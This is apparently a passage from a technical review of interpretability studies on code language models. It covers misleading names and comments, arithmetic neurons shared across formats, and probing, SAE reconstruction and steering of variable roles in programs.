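In the loop experiments, both versions of a program have the same answer. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied programs in which a name or comment suggests one answer and the code gives another. They wrote 45 short Python snippets in three versions. In the first, the names and code agree. The second changes a word in a name or comment, for instance from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code instead. These are the two edits that the two-number model requires.

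Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the output. The table gives the share that matched what the code really does:

| Model | Names and code agree | Name or comment changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The second version leaves the code unchanged, so the misleading word alone must have caused the drop. Many of the wrong answers matched what the word suggested, up to 49 percent of all answers in one setting. The models therefore use names and comments when they predict what code returns. These results don't show how often this happens in practice, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only snippets that had misled at least one of the models.

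They next used activation patching to trace the conflict, swapping single activations between an agreeing and a conflicting version. Their recovery score is 0 if a swap has no effect and 1 if it moves the preference between the two answers all the way to its value in the other version. For example, if the logit of `True` minus that of `False` is 2 in one version and −1 in the other, a swap that raises the difference from −1 to 0.5 has a recovery of 0.5.

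Recovery was highest at the changed word around layer 2 (a median of 1.01) and at the last token around layers 23 to 26 (1.00). The set-up almost guarantees both values. Only the changed word differs between the prompts, so replacing its activation in an early layer amounts to switching prompts. Replacing the last token's activation in a late layer amounts to replacing the output.

The tokens in between are more informative. Typically only one of them had a recovery of at least 0.3, and the median among such tokens was 0.52, around layers 10 and 11. In one snippet, the code tests whether a number is even but the misleading word is "odd", and the effect passed through the `0` in the test. That token is identical in both versions, but its activation had taken on information from the misleading word. The model's representation of the code therefore depended on the name, and a later step that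 relied on it would be misled even without attending to the name. These swaps also avoid the problem of the stripped prompt, because they leave the whole program in place.

The conflict also affected the unit tests that the models wrote for the snippets. The share of assertions that passed fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Up to 15 percent of assertions couldn't reveal the conflict because they used inputs for which both readings give the same result. A failing test isn't always a mistake. If a function called `is_even` returns true for odd numbers, a test that follows the name has found a bug. Abdelsalam and colleagues accept that the snippets don't show which source is right, so they report what each assertion agrees with as well as whether it passes.

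### The same arithmetic in symbols, words and code

A model may also get a calculation right in one format and wrong in another. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9 percent of a set of multiplications when they were written as Python, 75.4 percent when they were written in symbols and 65.3 percent when they were written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the model uses different parts of its network for the three formats.

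They built on work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a rough rule. For 47 + 36, one neuron might boost results between 80 and 90 and another might boost results that end in 3, so 83 gets a boost from both.

For each format, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by how much replacing their activations changed the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. Addition and subtraction still worked almost normally when they set every other neuron in these layers to its average activation, provided the shared neurons were drawn from roughly the top 100 to 500 per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing equally many random ones did little. The shared neurons were therefore both sufficient and necessary in these tests, although attention and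 the first sixteen layers ran as usual and could still have done much of the preparation.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved when they were written as code or in words, but failed when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of multiplications, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

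But the two runs have the same correct answer, and the copied neurons sit at the last token in layers where the model is already producing that answer. A probe could read the answer with more than 50 percent accuracy from layer 19. Copying the activations may therefore only transfer the finished answer, 83. In that case, the formats share the neurons that write the result but could still calculate it differently. If activations from 52 + 19 made the model answer 71 to a question about 47 + 36, that would confirm that the neurons carry results. Showing a shared calculation would require changing a single number earlier in one format and finding that the same neurons update the result in the same way in the others.

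On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same labels (the kinds of rule they follow) in all three formats, ranging from 20.1 percent for multiplication to 53.9 percent for addition. Partial agreement was higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between two formats. For multiplication the overlap was 0.76, but shuffling the labels among the neurons already gave 0.57, because many neurons share several common labels.

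## Variable roles: recovery, fidelity and control compared

Each study discussed so far recovered its own concepts and tested them in its own way. When one concept looks influential and another doesn't, the difference could come from the concepts, the models or the tests. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, by Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, makes comparison easier by applying several tests to the same concepts. The paper measures how accurately a probe can read what a variable does in a program and how much of that information survives in an SAE's reconstruction. It also tests whether the corresponding directions can change the code a model writes without breaking it.

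### What a variable does in a program

The concepts come from research on teaching programming. Sajaniemi (2002), in *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers*, examined 109 programs from Pascal textbooks and found that nine roles covered nearly all of their variables. According to *Changes in the Role Set* (2005), the list later grew to eleven. This Python function contains three of them:

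```
def summarise(prices):
    total = 0
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        total += prices[i]
        if prices[i] > best:
            best = prices[i]
    return total, best
```

With the prices 3, 8 and 5, the variables take these values:

| Variable | Values in the loop | Role |
|---|---|---|
| `i` | 0, 1, 2 | Stepper: its values are predictable from the start |
| `total` | 3, 11, 16 | Gatherer: it accumulates the effect of each item |
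| `best` | 3, 8, 8 | Most-wanted holder: it keeps the best item so far |

A variable's role depends on the values it takes and where they come from, not on how the program uses them. Sajaniemi explains in *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables* that a stepper is a stepper whether the program uses it as an index or prints it for debugging. The form of a single line isn't enough to identify a role. If the fifth line were `total += 2`, it would still be an addition, but `total` would go through 2, 4 and 6 and be a stepper.

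### Labels from static rules

Vasson and colleagues specified a rule for each role, and coding agents turned the rules into queries for Joern, a tool that represents a program as a graph of its syntax, control flow and data dependencies. For example, a variable qualifies as a most-wanted holder only if the code compares a candidate with the variable's current value, replaces that value depending on the result, and makes no other assignments that conflict with the role. These static rules analyse the source code without running it, so they also work on isolated files.

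The researchers labeled variables in 126,926 files written in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The files contain about 3.5 million variables, and 1.7 million of them received at least one role. Three quarters of the labels were "fixed value", while only 1,499 variables were labeled "most-wanted holder".

To check the labels, an annotator assigned roles to 660 variables without seeing the rules' output. The table's third column gives the share of the rules' labels that the annotator agreed with, and the last column gives the share of the annotator's labels that the rules found.

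| Role | What the variable does | Labels confirmed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | 83% | 61% |
| Stepper | Goes through predictable values | 96% | 58% |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | 100% | 79% |
| Follower | Takes its values from another variable | 90% | 82% |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest item | 67% | 47% |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best item so far | 90% | 100% |
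| Gatherer | Accumulates the effect of items | 90% | 72% |
| One-way flag | Has two values and changes at most once | 100% | 81% |
| Container | Stores elements that come and go | 73% | 81% |
| Organizer | Stores elements that only change order | 85% | 89% |
| Temporary | Holds a value briefly | 83% | 59% |

The sample was chosen to include many rare roles and likely misses, so these percentages don't describe the whole corpus. But they suggest that the rules miss a role more often than they assign one that isn't there. The rules left 324 of the sampled variables without a role, and the annotator found one for at least 92 of these.

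Variable roles are less objective than types or test results, so some disagreement about them is unavoidable. *Roles of Variables in Experts' Programming Knowledge* (Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto, 2005) describes roles as cognitive concepts without a unique definition. A variable that goes through the Fibonacci numbers may be a stepper to a mathematician who knows the sequence, but a gatherer to a novice who sees each number as a new sum. The paper also cites a study in which computing teachers assigned roles with 85 percent accuracy.

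### Reading roles from activations

A model that reads from left to right has no information about the rest of the line when it reaches `total` in `total += prices[i]`. The researchers therefore added another mention of the variable after the statement, as in `print(total)`, and recorded the activation there.

Each variable with a given role was paired with one that lacked that label but came from the same programming language and had the same kind of declaration. The two were also as similar as possible in features such as name length and the number of surrounding loops and assignments. This matching makes it harder for a probe to succeed merely by detecting that gatherers tend to occur in loops.

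The researchers trained linear probes on about 5,300 pairs and tested them on 4,238 others, using five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the range across models after averaging each model's results over all eleven roles and four layers. The last column comes from a second test, described below.

| What the predictor reads | AUROC on matched pairs | Original ranked above its edited version |
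|---|---|---|
| The activation | 0.906 to 0.913 | 81.3% to 87.7% |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 0.857 to 0.881 | 73.9% to 78.4% |
| 64 SAE features | 0.853 to 0.878 | 72.2% to 75.3% |
| One SAE feature | 0.722 to 0.782 | 62.2% to 71.3% |

Vasson and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on short strings of characters, one from the variable's name and the other from the code up to the inserted mention. The probes did better than both classifiers for every role and model, but the margin was sometimes small. For most-wanted holders, the code classifier had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes and 0.75 for single SAE features. A constant answer would score 0.5 on these pairs. A line such as `if x < min` reveals a lot about the role, so much of the probes' success on this role doesn't require anything a language model has learned.

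The probes depend very little on the variable's own name. Giving the variable a neutral name reduced the name classifier to chance but lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. However, other names and the comments stayed in place, and a comment such as "running total" could reveal the role by itself. The averages also hide large differences between languages; for steppers, the AUROC was 0.972 in Python but only 0.682 in JavaScript. This gap is hard to reconcile with a single representation of steppers shared by all languages, unless the labels are much worse in JavaScript.

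The rules supplied the labels for training and testing, so these scores measure how well the activations predict the rules' output, including its mistakes. The researchers also asked twelve models directly whether a variable had a given role, providing the role's definition and the code. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, was right 72.1 percent of the time when it was also shown eight examples. The probes were right 83 percent of the time on a different set of pairs, even though they read activations from smaller models. The activations may contain information that the models don't use when they answer. But the probes may also have scored higher because they could learn the rules' quirks from thousands of examples, while the models had only a definition and eight examples.

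### Edits that remove the role

Variables in a matched pair usually come from different programs, so they may still differ in ways other than their behaviour. The second test instead changes a variable's role within one program. In the example, replacing `total += prices[i]` with `total = prices[i]` turns `total` from a gatherer into a most-recent holder, while the names and the loop stay the same.

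Across 1,698 such pairs, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81 to 88 percent of the time. The figure was 75 percent for the code classifier and exactly 50 percent for the name classifier, because the names hadn't changed. So the probes respond to what a variable does. But with fixed thresholds chosen on other data, they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables.

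Some invented scores show how both results can hold. Suppose a probe labels a variable a gatherer when its score is above 0.50:

| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Edited | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The original version scores higher than the edited one in six of the seven programs, but five of the seven edited versions still score above the threshold. Features that both versions share don't affect which one scores higher, but they do affect whether each score passes a threshold used for all programs. For example, a variable that starts at zero before a loop and has a name like `total` can score high even when the program no longer adds anything up.

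Using the probe to find gatherers would produce many false alarms from variables that merely look like gatherers. These false alarms don't show that the model confuses the two cases, because the matched pairs let the probe use the surrounding code as well as the variable's behaviour. A probe trained on edited pairs might find a direction that separates the two cases better.

Language models, not people, judged whether each edit had removed the role, and they could see the proposed answer. They rejected only three of the 333 cases in the final batch. Even so, bad edits are unlikely to explain the false alarms. If one edit in ten had left the role intact and the probes had labeled all of those positive, the probes would still have been wrong about at least 64 percent of the remaining edits.

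The inserted mention may also cause the model to gather information about the variable that it wouldn't otherwise represent. The researchers tested this at one layer of each model by training separate probes at three positions. At the variable's own name in the statement, the probes ranked the original higher 50 to 59 percent of the time, as expected when the model hasn't read most of the line yet. At the end of the statement, with no insertion, they did so 79 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 92 percent at the inserted mention. The models therefore represent most of this information when they read ordinary code.

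### What SAE reconstructions lose

Probes that read an SAE's reconstruction did worse at noticing the edits. In the notation of *SAIF* (2025), which uses SAEs to study how models follow instructions, an activation $z$ consists of the reconstruction and an error:

$$z = \text{SAE}(z) + \epsilon$$

A probe on the reconstruction can't use anything in $\epsilon$, and even a small $\epsilon$ can contain the whole difference between two roles. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) for a gatherer and (10, −1) after the edit, and the SAE reconstructs both as (10, 0). The reconstruction retains 99 percent of the activation's squared length (100/101), but a probe can no longer tell the two versions apart. Training can even lead to this result under the loss from the Gemma 2 section. Adding a feature for the second number would reduce the squared error by 1 but add a penalty of λ, so it would increase the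 loss if λ is greater than 1.

The share of pairs ranked correctly fell by 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points across the five models when the probes read reconstructions instead of activations, and all five drops were statistically clear. On the matched pairs, the AUROC fell by less than 6 points. The SAEs seem to preserve differences between programs better than differences between a program and its edited version. Vasson and colleagues tested only linear probes, so the reconstructions may still contain some of the missing information in a form that linear probes don't detect.

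Relying on a single feature loses more. The selected feature for one-way flags in Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.949 on matched pairs but 0.354 on the edits, so the edited versions tended to activate it more than the originals. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, describes it as a feature for "boolean data types", which is probably a better description, since a one-way flag that loses its role can still be a Boolean. The feature for most-wanted holders is also active in a sentence about finding the lowest fares, and its AUROC fell from 0.848 on matched pairs to 0.474 on the edits. Combining 64 features nearly matched the full reconstruction, so the information about a role appears to be spread over many features.

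### Steering towards a role

To test control, the researchers had three Gemma models write programs for MBPP, the Python benchmark that Tahimic and Cheng used. They added the direction of a role's selected feature to one layer at every generated token, then used the static rules to check whether the role appeared in the program. They chose the steering strength using half of the tasks and tested it on the rest.

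Let $R_{\text{ref}}$ be 1 if the benchmark's reference solution contains the role, $R_0$ be 1 if the model's unsteered program does, and $R_\alpha$ be 1 if the steered program does. The two scores are

$$\text{Sufficiency} = P(R_\alpha = 1 \mid R_{\text{ref}} = 1,\ R_0 = 0)$$

$$\text{Spurious induction} = P(R_\alpha = 1 \mid R_{\text{ref}} = 0,\ R_0 = 0)$$

Sufficiency is the rate at which steering adds a role that the reference solution has and the unsteered program lacks. Spurious induction is the rate at which it adds a role that neither has. Both names imply more than the scores measure, because neither score depends on whether the program works.

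Code can omit roles found in the reference solution, or add others, and still be correct. `return sum(prices), max(prices)` has no stepper, gatherer or most-wanted holder, but for a list of positive prices it gives the same result as the example function. According to course material from Aalto University, roles matter to human programmers and not to the computer. If the reference solution used the short version, a correct loop written by a model would count towards spurious induction.

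Steering rarely added the intended role. For a representative set of features in Gemma 2 2B, the positive sufficiency scores were only 0.10 to 0.19, and spurious induction was also low. Steering did sometimes change related syntax. After steering towards steppers, the share of programs with a `range` call rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by 9 in Gemma 3 4B. The stepper direction may therefore promote a familiar way of writing loops without controlling how a variable behaves.

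### Removing a role

The researchers also removed each feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, as Tahimic and Cheng had done. They considered only programs in which the role appeared in both the reference solution and the model's own. Each case in the table combines one feature with one task, so a task can appear more than once.

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the new program passed | Old program passed too |
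|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

Removal often made a role disappear, but the program usually stopped working too. In Gemma 3 4B, both the old and the new program were free of syntax errors in only 4 of 30 cases for gatherers and 11 of 48 for steppers. A model that no longer writes valid code will also write fewer gatherers, so the second column alone is little evidence about the role.

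The random controls support the same conclusion. For each feature, the researchers also removed the directions of ten random SAE features from the same layer. Removing the direction for most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one of the random directions. Across all features, the share of cases in which the role disappeared and the program passed was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points higher than for the random directions. For steering towards a role, the corresponding difference was 0.9 to 1.9 points. All six confidence intervals for these differences included zero.

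Another experiment tested whether any steering strength could change variable roles without breaking programs. It compared probe directions with SAE directions at equal strength, for up to four roles in each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each combination of model and role had twelve tasks for choosing the strength, and a strength qualified only if it caused no net loss of correct programs on those tasks. For ten of the eleven combinations, no qualifying strength did better than not steering.

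The exception was most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B. Five of its twelve test tasks could show whether steering added the role:

| Direction added | Role appeared | Role appeared and tests passed | Correct programs on all 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| SAE feature | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| Random direction | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| Random SAE feature | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 |

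The probe and SAE directions seem to make the role more likely to appear, since it appeared in seven of ten steered programs and one of ten controls. But they produced no more programs that both worked and contained the role than a random direction did, and five tasks are too few to tell small differences from chance.

### A successful repair and six random cases

Individual examples can give a very different impression. When asked to find the most frequent item in a list, Gemma 3 4B wrote only `return 0` without steering. When steered towards a most-wanted holder, it wrote a search that kept track of the highest count so far and the item with that count. The new program passed all three tests, so it looks as though adding the concept supplied the missing idea.

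Vasson and colleagues present this as a selected case. Steering turned a failing program into a passing one in 8 of the 292 cases they evaluated in the two smaller Gemma models. Some of these repairs, including one to a program that computes the volume of a cuboid, didn't add the intended role, so the role can't explain them. In six other cases that the researchers drew at random, every steered program failed its tests. In one of these, steering left the loop unchanged, and the model added code in another programming language after it.

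The models solved only 27 and 12 percent of the tasks without steering, so six failures aren't surprising and are little evidence of how much harm steering does. They do show how unrepresentative the repaired search is. In one of the selected failures, steering added a walker to a correct program but also replaced a substring check with an equality check, and the program then passed one test instead of three. By the rules' labels alone, this would count as a successful addition of the role.

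### Why weak control doesn't show that roles are unused

The directions may have caused the failure. Most of the steering experiments used single SAE features, which predicted roles worst and sometimes tracked something else, such as Booleans. Probe directions predicted roles better, but the researchers' procedure usually chose a steering strength of zero for them. It did so for ten of the eleven combinations above, and for four of five probes in a larger experiment on steppers in Gemma 3 12B, so the final tests give little evidence of what these directions can do. Another weakness is that it isn't fully clear from the records how the researchers arrived at the steering strengths in the larger experiment.

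Steering may also have targeted the wrong moment. The probes read a variable's role after the model has processed the statement that reveals it. To write a gatherer, the model would have to represent the role before that statement exists, and it might represent it differently then. A role also belongs to a particular variable, but the researchers added the same vector at every generated token, and that vector doesn't specify whether `total` or `best` should be the gatherer.

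Whole programs are also a demanding measure. In many tasks, it is hard to change a variable's role without changing the answer, and a model can replace a loop with a call to `sum`. Small models fail most of the tasks anyway, so there are few chances to observe a change that preserves correctness. The confidence intervals therefore don't rule out modest effects.

A test of reading code would avoid several of these problems. The prompt would contain the example function followed by the list 3, 8, 5, and the model would predict the final value of `total`, which is 16. The experimenter would then replace the activation at the end of `total += prices[i]`, in a middle layer, with the one from a version of the function that has `total = prices[i]`. The list comes after the function, so the new activation can't contain the answer. If the model relies on the role represented there, its prediction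 should move towards 5, the last price. As a control, the activation could come from a version with `total = total + prices[i]`, which changes the text but not the role. The prediction should then stay at 16.
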